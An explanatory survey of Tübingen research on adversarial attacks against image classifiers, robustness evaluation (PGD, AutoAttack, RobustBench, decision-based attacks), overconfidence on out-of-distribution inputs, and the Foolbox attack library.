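# Tübingen research on testing adversarial robustness and on overconfidence far from the training data

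## Two ways image classifiers mislead, and the Tübingen groups that studied them

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. These programs have two weaknesses that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal. A change to the picture too small for a person to notice can alter the class they assign, and they can assign a class with near-total confidence to a picture of something not on the list. Since 2017, several research groups in Tübingen, a university town in southern Germany, have worked on both. Much of their work on small changes concerns measurement, because researchers kept publishing defences that turned out to be far weaker than reported. Their work on overconfidence has produced proofs, training methods and corrections to widely used tests.

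### From image to confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers per image, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes one raw score per class from them, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. To read the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ as probabilities, one applies the softmax function:

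$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 67%. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying them by ten gives 20, 10 and 0, which raises the confidence above 99.99%, although the ranking of the classes, and therefore the answer, stays the same. Confidence depends on the scale of the logits, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. This causes problems in both lines of research.

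Training usually adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For an image whose correct class is $y$, this loss is $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when the network gives $y$ a probability close to one and large when it gives $y$ a probability close to zero.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The definition needs the limit because otherwise anyone could fool a classifier by replacing the picture with another one. Researchers call the set of permitted changes the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as the set of all valid images whose distance from the original is at most a number epsilon.

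The changes an attacker can make depend on how distance is measured. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. For CIFAR-10, epsilon is usually 8/255, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. The l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and its usual limit is 0.5. An attacker could use all of that to shift one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly and shift every value by only about 2.3/255.

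These are the limits used by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public ranking of robust models. They come from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that any change within the limits should leave the true label the same. Croce and colleagues grant that resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A slight rotation or shift in colour can go well beyond the limits while a cat in the image remains recognisable.

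Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. It is very hard to compute because there are so many possible changes. The l-infinity set around one CIFAR-10 image is a cube with $2^{3072}$ corners, plus all the points inside it. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that existing exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size.

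In practice, researchers run an attack, which is a search for a point in the set that the classifier gets wrong. If the search finds one, the classifier has failed on that image. If it finds none, either no such point exists or the search was poor, and the result doesn't show which. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the worse the attack, the higher the bound. Researchers who test a new defence with a badly tuned attack can overstate its robustness without meaning to. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value, especially for networks whose training did not include the certification.

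### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the default. It starts at the original image or at a random point near it. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives for each number the direction that makes the loss grow. Each number then moves one fixed step in that direction. If the result has left the allowed set, the attacker projects it back, which for l-infinity means clipping every value to within 8/255 of where it began. Then the procedure repeats:

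$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\Pi_S$ is the projection onto the allowed set $S$, $\alpha$ is the step size and $L$ is the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size epsilon.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images, Mądry and colleagues minimise the average of the worst loss that an allowed change $\delta$ can produce:

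$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so PGD approximates the solution. Each training step uses PGD to attack the current batch, then trains the model on the resulting images. Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3% for the larger of their CIFAR-10 architectures.

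The second network kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Three years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks, on a CIFAR-10 model from the same work and measured 44.04% accuracy, compared with the reported 47.04%. These declines are modest and due entirely to better attacks, and adversarial training is among the few defences that nobody has broken.

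Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find points with much higher loss than PGD does. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for their own networks, but it fails badly for networks whose gradients carry no useful information.

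### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the name for that condition: the gradients are useless to an attacker, and the model is no more robust for it. The logits make it easy to produce. Take any undefended classifier and multiply its logits by 1,000. It gives the same answer as before on every possible image, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, however, is

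$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

For a correctly classified image, $p_y$ is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and rounds the other probabilities to 0. Every term in the gradient is then zero, so PGD takes only steps of length zero. The image never changes and therefore counts as robust.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The gradients were zero in almost every coordinate, and an attack on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on clean images. AutoAttack as a whole brought it down to 40.22%. Simply dividing the logits by a constant made plain PGD far more effective. (Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so they had evidently not relied on the attack that fails.)

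Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year and found that seven depended on masked gradients. Some contained a step with no derivative, some added randomness, and some ran a computation so deep that the gradient exploded or vanished. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

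Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs. One is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, doing better than a white-box attack, which also uses its internals and gradients. The white-box attack has more information, so if it does worse, something is wrong with the gradients. Another is a success rate below 100% when there is no limit on the size of the change. The attacker could then replace the image outright, so any lower rate means the attack is broken. Wieland Brendel's group in Tübingen later built a formal check along these lines. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, the group modifies a network slightly so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then reruns the original attack to see whether it succeeds. The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences.

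### Inputs that belong to no class

The second weakness, overconfidence on inputs far from the training data, can arise without an attacker. In-distribution inputs resemble the classifier's training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs belong to none of its classes. If a CIFAR-10 network receives a photograph of a house number, softmax still divides 100% among cat, ship, truck and the other seven classes, because it has no entry for "none of these". The best available outcome is 10% for each class, so that low confidence can serve as a warning.

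Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, call low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier, and prove that ReLU networks, a very common type, violate it. Confidence is more useful closer to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used it as a detection score, treating images above a threshold as in-distribution and flagging those below it. They found confidence misleading as a probability of being right, but useful for ranking. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still rated this baseline as nontrivial to beat.

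Researchers mostly compare such detectors using two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. "Positive" here means in-distribution, as in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), and a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts.

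The same AUROC can accompany very different false positive rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images. If 90% of the outliers score below every genuine image and the other 10% score above every one, AUROC is 90% and the false positive rate is 10%. If instead 90% of the genuine images score above every outlier and the other 10% score below every one, AUROC is still 90%, but the false positive rate is 100%, because accepting 95% of the genuine images requires a threshold below every outlier's score.

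Results also depend heavily on the choice of outliers. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects AUROC values from earlier papers. In three of them, plain confidence scored between 89.9% and 91.8% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. In the paper that reported 91.8%, the same method scored only 77.6% on a mixed set of outliers.

### The worst case instead of the average

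AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so a detector can score very well on it even when a short search would find a meaningless image that gets 99% confidence. The two lines of Tübingen research share the idea of searching for that image and judging a classifier by the worst input in a stated set.

AutoAttack combines several attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them fools the classifier. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 30% of the test images, with no overlap between the two sets. The average accuracy under attack is 70%, but the classifier has failed on 60% of the images, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%.

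For out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, Hein and colleagues first trained networks to give low confidence on average over random noise images, but the networks still gave high confidence on other images close to the noise. So they used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search around each noise image for the point of highest confidence, and trained on that point instead. This is the same procedure as adversarial training, except that the search maximizes confidence instead of classification loss.

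RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions such as blur and fog. For these, Croce and colleagues report average rather than worst-case performance, because no adversary chooses the corruption.

### Who did the work

Matthias Bethge's lab, where Brendel was a postdoctoral researcher, built the attack library Foolbox and developed decision-based attacks, black-box attacks that need only the predicted class. The lab has since moved on to AI agents that keep improving after deployment. Brendel has been a fellow at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a machine learning research institute, since September 2023.

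Matthias Hein's group did most of the remaining work. Hein holds an endowed chair in machine learning, according to the University of Tübingen's *Matthias Hein* page. Francesco Croce, a doctoral student there from 2018 to 2023, worked on AutoAttack and RobustBench. After a postdoctoral position at EPFL in Lausanne, he became an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland in October 2025. Julian Bitterwolf and Alexander Meinke worked mainly on OOD detection. Maximilian Augustin worked mainly on OOD detection and on using generated images to explain classifiers, and was still publishing with Hein in 2025. Meinke's later papers, in ML Anthology's *Meinke, Alexander* listing, are about situational awareness in language models.

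Philipp Hennig's group, also at the university, worked with Hein on Bayesian remedies for overconfidence. Hennig now co-directs the Tübingen AI Center with Bethge. The partners on RobustBench included Maksym Andriushchenko, Edoardo Debenedetti and Nicolas Flammarion at EPFL, and Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal at Princeton. Andriushchenko was at Saarland University when he and Hein wrote the 2018 paper on ReLU networks. He is now a principal investigator at ELLIS Institute Tübingen, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs tragen bei zum International AI Safety Report 2026*.

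## Attacks that follow the decision boundary

An attack that follows gradients is limited by the gradients the model supplies. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final answer. They sorted the existing attacks by the information each one needs and pointed out that every kind had a simple countermeasure. Masking the gradients stops attacks that use them. Adding a little randomness inside the model stops attacks that estimate the gradient from the scores of slightly different images. Transfer attacks fool a substitute model that the attacker has trained, in the hope that the same images also fool the target. Training the target on adversarial examples from several substitutes had weakened nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition.

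Brendel and colleagues argued that an attack that uses only the model's predicted class is much harder to block by accident. Such an attack is also closer to what an outsider can do to a commercial product, which rarely outputs its logits.

### A random walk from the wrong side

Most attacks start at the original image and move away from it until the label changes. The Boundary Attack moves toward the original, starting from an image, however far away, that the classifier already assigns to a different class. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, the attacker draws random pixel values for the starting image until the classifier gives a class other than the original's. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class, the starting image is a real photograph of that class.

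Call the original image $x$, the current image $\tilde{x}$ and the Euclidean distance between them $D$. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw Gaussian noise, scale it to a small fraction $\sigma$ of $D$ and add it to $\tilde{x}$.
2. Project the result onto the sphere of radius $D$ around $x$. The image has now moved sideways, no nearer to the original and no further from it.
3. Query the classifier. If it gives the correct class again, discard the proposal and start a new round.
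4. Otherwise move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards $x$, which shrinks the distance to $(1-\tau)D$, and query again. Keep the new image only if the classifier still gets it wrong.

The distance can therefore only fall. The attack adjusts both fractions as it runs. At a small enough scale, the boundary between right and wrong answers is nearly flat, so a random sideways step from a point on it lands on the wrong side about half the time. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps land there, they are too long for the boundary to be nearly flat over that distance, and the attack shortens them. If half or more do, it lengthens them. The attack reduces the inward fraction $\tau$ when too many inward steps fail and increases it when most succeed. Near the closest point on the boundary, almost no inward step succeeds, so $\tau$ goes to zero and the attack stops.

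Masked gradients do not affect the Boundary Attack. Given the same random draws, it would take exactly the same steps on the earlier example network whether or not the logits were multiplied by 1,000.

The drawback is that each query yields only a yes or no, so the attack needs many queries. On ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image before the attack converged. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient attack that minimises a weighted sum of the distance and a misclassification term, needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear at each step and moves to the nearest class boundary, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

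### Perturbation sizes in the 2017 tests

Brendel and colleagues scored each attack by the squared change it made per pixel value, where smaller is better. They took the median over 1,000 images for MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and over 250 for ImageNet.

| Untargeted attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
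|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The last three columns are for ImageNet networks. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the CIFAR-10 result corresponds to an l2 distance of about 0.13, roughly a quarter of the usual limit of 0.5. The ResNet-50 result corresponds to a typical change of less than a tenth of one brightness step per colour value. In untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack beat Carlini-Wagner on every network except the MNIST one, though Carlini-Wagner ran with its default settings. DeepFool beat the Boundary Attack on all three ImageNet networks. In targeted attacks, Carlini-Wagner was ahead of the Boundary Attack on all three networks tested, narrowly on CIFAR-10 (3.0 against 3.3 ×10⁻⁵)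 and clearly on VGG-19 (5.7 against 9.9 ×10⁻⁶).

A random walk can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image. Each run ended at one of two perturbations, which were similar in size.

### Defensive distillation and Clarifai

Defensive distillation was a well-known defence whose apparent strength came from masked gradients. The defender trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature $T$, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's output probabilities, also at temperature $T$. In use, the second network runs at temperature 1, so its softmax receives values $T$ times larger than in training. In the original tests, the defence cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later recovered almost all of the lost success rate by attacking the logits instead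 of the softmax output.

Brendel and colleagues gave their attack only the predicted class. On MNIST, the median squared change to the image was 3.6 × 10⁻³ for an ordinary network and 4.2 × 10⁻³ for a distilled one, while the fast gradient sign method failed altogether on the distilled network. On CIFAR-10, distillation more than doubled the median, from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 13 × 10⁻⁶, but because the change is squared, the distance increased by only about half.

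They also attacked two models that the company Clarifai sells as an online service, one for recognising over 500 brands and the other for over 10,000 celebrities. The service returns confidence scores, but they did not let the attack use them. For some pictures, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the squared change was again around 10⁻⁷. For most it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a typical change of 8 to 25 brightness steps per colour value, and some of those images show faint noise. The paper gives ten examples but no success rate. The examples show that an outsider with no knowledge of a commercial model can fool it, but not how often this works or how much effort it takes.

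### Walking the boundary with gradients

Two years later, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) introduced a successor, usually called the Brendel-Bethge attack, in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. It also starts at a wrongly classified image far from the original and follows the boundary toward the original, but it uses gradients to choose each step instead of relying only on the model's labels. In their experiments, the starting point was the nearest image in the dataset that the model assigned to a different class (or to the target class). A binary search of at most ten steps between that image and the original then found the boundary.

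The boundary is the set of images where the correct class $y$ and a competing class $t$ have equal logits, so that the margin $z_y - z_t$ is zero. The gradient of the margin, $b$, is perpendicular to the boundary and shows how it is oriented at the current point. The attack then solves a small optimisation problem for the next step $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert x-\tilde{x}-\delta\rVert_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le \tilde{x}+\delta\le 1,\quad b^{\top}\delta=c,\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\le r$$

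The quantity to minimise is the distance that remains to the original after the step, in whichever norm the evaluator has chosen. The first constraint keeps the pixel values valid. In the second, $c$ is the amount that brings the margin to zero if the boundary is locally flat, so the step ends on the boundary. The third keeps the step inside a trust region, a neighbourhood small enough for the flat approximation to hold. The radius $r$ is the only setting that needs tuning. General-purpose solvers were too slow and too unstable in high dimensions, so Brendel and colleagues derived their own for the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. (The l0 norm counts how many values change, and the l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes.)

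Starting at the boundary avoids saturation, which happens where the network is nearly certain of its answer. On the boundary the two leading classes have equal logits, so neither probability can exceed one half, and the gradient does not vanish. Some defences also flatten the model's output around each training image. PGD starts inside this flat region, whereas the Brendel-Bethge attack approaches it from outside. The attack assumes that the margin has a usable derivative at the boundary, so a non-differentiable step inside the model can defeat it, though not the Boundary Attack.

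The tests covered six models and 1,000 images each, with five repetitions and extensive tuning for every attack. For l-infinity attacks, Brendel and colleagues set the perturbation limit separately for each model, so that the best attack reduced the model's accuracy to roughly 50%.

| Model (untargeted attacks) | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Brendel-Bethge | Median l2 distance, Carlini-Wagner | Median l2 distance, Brendel-Bethge |
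|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 76.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 32.1% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet, logit pairing | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

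The new attack was at least as good in every row. Across all the norms and the targeted tests, it did worse only once, on the model trained with logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, where a version of PGD reduced accuracy to 0.6% and the new attack reduced it to 0.9%. The margins vary widely, and gradient masking doesn't explain all of them. PGD came within a point of the new attack on the distilled network, where masking is well documented, but fell 14 points short on an ordinary ResNet-50. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the kind of model that most later research tries to measure, the gain was a tenth of a point.

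The practical advantages were clearer. The l2 version came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, whereas Carlini-Wagner often needed several hundred. Changing the trust region a hundredfold in either direction reduced performance by less than 15%, while a tenfold change in Carlini-Wagner's learning rate reduced its performance by almost 50%.

This attack's weak point is that it needs a starting image. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) listed this as a drawback, along with the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem at each step. Their attack instead starts at the original image and takes projected gradient steps inside a ball. It shrinks the ball whenever the current image fools the model and enlarges it otherwise.

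In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks at default settings. The Brendel-Bethge attack in the software library Foolbox was among the worst on CIFAR-10, succeeding on only 38% to 43% of images even with no limit on the size of the change. Without a limit, an attack succeeds as soon as it finds a misclassified starting image, so the failures most likely come from the search for a start rather than the walk along the boundary. The researchers also found that the original code crashes unless every image in a batch has a valid start.

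### Cutting the number of queries

Other groups kept to labels alone and tried to make each query count for more. The Boundary Attack throws away every failed proposal, although a failure also reveals where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures. From a point on the boundary they probe $B$ random directions $u_b$ at a tiny distance $h$ and average them:

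$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(\tilde{x}+h\,u_b)\,u_b$$

Here $\phi$ is $+1$ if the classifier gets the probe wrong and $-1$ if it gets it right, so the weighted average of the probe directions points across the boundary to the wrong side. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected direction of this average approaches that of the true gradient as $h$ goes to zero. The attack steps in the estimated direction, returns to the boundary by binary search, and repeats.

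With 1,000 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median l2 distance of 0.56, against 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. With 20,000 queries, the figures were 0.13 and 0.27. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack reached 2.30 with 5,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to reach 2.71. Such savings determine whether an attack is practical. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so a full Boundary Attack of 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours for one picture.

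Chen and colleagues also tested defences on MNIST. Within an l-infinity limit of 0.3, their attack fooled a distilled network on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and on 99% after 50,000. It fooled an adversarially trained network on 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries, slightly more than an iterative gradient attack with full access to the network (7.4%) and close to the best white-box results. They recommend the method as a first check on any new defence. They also note that all decision-based attacks need many queries close to the boundary, so a service could restrict those queries or answer "unknown" when confidence is low.

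Other attacks search over directions. For an l-infinity attack, a direction assigns plus or minus to every pixel value, and the best direction is the one along which the label changes at the smallest radius. RayS, published in 2020, flips ever smaller blocks of signs and keeps a flip if the radius shrinks. Measuring a radius by binary search takes about ten queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, observed that two directions can be compared without measuring either radius, by finding one distance at which one direction changes the label and the other doesn't. If the distance tried is the median of the likely radii, and the two radii are independent, it separates the pair with probability one half. A comparison should then take two tries on average, with two queries each, and in practice they measured between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison.

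On six undefended ImageNet networks, their attack succeeded on more than 99% of images with an average of 198 to 686 queries, under a generous limit of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. Their figures for competing attacks warrant some caution. They report that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 12.7% of images for ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries. Chen and colleagues had reported a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, which means the attack succeeded on more than half of the images at a much stricter limit. Different weights and images may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the older attack ran in an unfavourable setup.

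### Work of 2025 and 2026

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) divides current decision-based attacks into those that rely on queries alone and those that also use a surrogate, a model the attacker owns and can differentiate. Surrogates have produced some of the largest recent reductions in queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds the surrogate's gradient to the directions the attack tries on the target, a method called Prior-OPT. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum, so that each step also uses the direction of earlier steps.

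In their tests on Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a mean l2 distance of 11.65 after 10,000 queries. Momentum alone gave 9.30, slightly worse than an older method without it (8.79). Restricting the search to a smaller set of coarse patterns reduced the distance to 3.92, and momentum with two surrogates reduced it to 3.05. Prior-OPT with the same two surrogates had already reached 3.12. Against CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, two surrogates raised the success rate from 30.7% to 78.8%. But using surrogates brings back the dependence on a substitute model that Brendel and colleagues had set out to avoid in 2017.

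Targeted attacks remain much harder. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses no surrogates and concentrates on finding a direction that reaches the target class at all. The method takes a photograph of that class, rotates, crops or recolours it at random, and turns its difference from the original image into a pattern of signs. It then uses one query to test whether the pattern leads to the right class. With 5,000 queries and changes limited to 0.03, it succeeds on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, against 51.8% for HopSkipJumpAttack. On ImageNet, with a limit of 0.2 that allows plainly visible changes, it succeeds on 40.2% of images, or 77.4% if the attacker has 30 photographs of the target class instead of one.

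The success rate drops to 5.7% against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and none of the four competing attacks exceeds 1.3%. Adversarial training evidently hinders an attacker who sees only labels and has a few thousand queries. But these figures would greatly overstate robustness if used to measure it. White-box attacks leave only 44% accuracy on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues' work at almost the same perturbation limit, although they have the easier goal of causing any wrong classification. Evaluators therefore use black-box attacks mainly to catch masked gradients. Square Attack, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, uses the model's scores as well as its label.

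## Foolbox and reproducible attack software

An attack library is a collection of ready-made attacks with a common interface, so a researcher can test a new defence against twenty attacks without programming any. It also lets different researchers run their tests with the same attack code. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which describes a library older than Foolbox, explains that if everyone writes their own attack code, a good result may come from a robust model or merely from a weak implementation of the attack.

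Two programmers who implement PGD from the same paper can easily end up with different attacks, because they have to choose the number and size of the steps, the loss, the number of random restarts and which image to return. Each of these choices can change the measured accuracy, and so can mistakes in the code.

### The 2017 release

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) complained in *Foolbox* that the code for most published attacks was either unavailable or tied to a single deep-learning framework (software for building neural networks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow). Their library splits the work into five parts, and a user can replace one without changing the others.

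- The model is a wrapper around the user's network that supplies predictions and gradients in a standard form. One special wrapper takes predictions from one network and gradients from another, so gradient attacks can run against a network with no usable gradients of its own.
- The criterion decides what counts as adversarial. By default this is any wrong class. A user can instead demand one particular class, or require that the correct class drop out of the top five.
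- The distance measures the size of the change, relative to the allowed range of pixel values.
- The attack does the searching. The first release had more than 15, and the reference code for the Boundary Attack joined them later.
- The result is an object that holds the perturbation along with the model, criterion and distance behind it. A second attack can take over from there, and a user can pause a long attack and resume it.

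Rauber and colleagues also asked users to report the Foolbox version, the images, the attacks, any changed settings, the criterion and the distance. Version numbers have three parts, and the third was supposed to change only for fixes that don't affect benchmark results. The project did not follow this rule. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, version 3.3.1 fixed a serious bug in an attack that adds salt-and-pepper noise. Version 3.3.3 fixed AdamPGD, a variant of PGD that was meant to use the Adam optimiser but had not been doing so. A paper that gives its version only as "Foolbox 3.3" therefore doesn't tell readers whether its attacks included these fixes.

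### Smallest perturbation or fixed limit

Foolbox's measure of robustness was the average size of the smallest change that fools the model:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\delta}\, d(x_i,\, x_i+\delta)\quad\text{such that } x_i+\delta \text{ is adversarial}$$

Foolbox's attacks tune their parameters automatically. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, normally needs a step size from the user, but Foolbox's version searches for the smallest step that produces an adversarial example.

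The more common measure today is accuracy at one fixed limit, and the two can disagree. Suppose two models classify the same five images correctly, and the smallest l-infinity changes that fool them, in brightness steps out of 255, are these:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean | Accuracy at limit 8 | Accuracy at limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4.4 | 40% | 40% |
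| Model B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 7.8 | 20% | 100% |

Model A looks twice as robust at the usual limit of 8, but model B has a much larger mean smallest perturbation and perfect accuracy at a limit of 4. On a plot of accuracy against the limit, the mean smallest perturbation is exactly the area under the curve, while accuracy at a fixed limit is a single point on it. Model A is the better choice for someone who really faces an attacker limited to 8 steps, but there is less reason to prefer it if 8 was chosen because other papers use it.

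The mean also has a weakness, because a single image can distort it. If model A's last image needed a change of 40 steps instead of 9, its mean would rise to 10.6 and exceed model B's, even though model A would still fail on three images after a change of one or two steps. Its median would stay at 2.

Both measures still depend on the strength of the attack, so Rauber and colleagues advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

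### Foolbox Native and EagerPy

The first two generations of Foolbox supported several frameworks by passing everything through NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. NumPy runs on the CPU, while networks usually run on a graphics card, so each exchange between attack and network required copying data between the two devices. Much of the attack's own arithmetic also ran on the slower CPU.

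For version 3, released in 2020 as Foolbox Native, the developers rewrote the library on top of a new layer called EagerPy (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020). EagerPy wraps an array from PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX or NumPy and forwards each operation to the framework the array came from, so the data stay on the graphics card. Someone writing an attack can compute the Euclidean length with `x.square().sum().sqrt()`, and the same line works in all four frameworks.

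Gradients were the hard part of EagerPy because PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX handle them differently. In PyTorch, a programmer marks an array for tracking, runs a backward pass and reads the gradient from the array. TensorFlow records operations on a "tape" and computes the gradient from that, while JAX turns a function into another function that returns its gradient. EagerPy uses the JAX style and reimplements it for PyTorch and TensorFlow, but not for NumPy, which has no automatic gradients. A large test suite checks that results agree across the frameworks.

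For version 3, the developers also rewrote every attack to process images in batches. It accepts a list of limits, so a single call can compute the accuracy curve. According to the *Foolbox* page on PyPI, version 3 is much faster than versions 1 and 2, but the measurements are in a folder in the code repository. Rauber and colleagues report that EagerPy itself adds virtually no overhead.

Independent timings are less favorable to Foolbox, though they compare it with a different library. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues timed Foolbox's basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start, at 692 seconds on CIFAR-10. PGD from AdvLib, a newer PyTorch library, took 282 seconds for practically the same number of passes through the network. When both processed one image at a time, the times were almost equal, at 10.2 and 10.0 seconds. The larger gap probably arose because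 AttackBench searches for the smallest perturbation limit that works for each image, and only AdvLib allows different limits within a batch.

### The same attack from different libraries

Foolbox's competitors were built with different priorities. *Machine Learning in Python* (2020) compares the versions that were current early that year. CleverHans did not yet support PyTorch, while Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) did. ART also offered attacks on decision trees and adversarial training, the latter of which Foolbox lacked. *Advbox* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) presents Baidu's toolbox, which added support for the PaddlePaddle framework and attacks on commercial cloud services.

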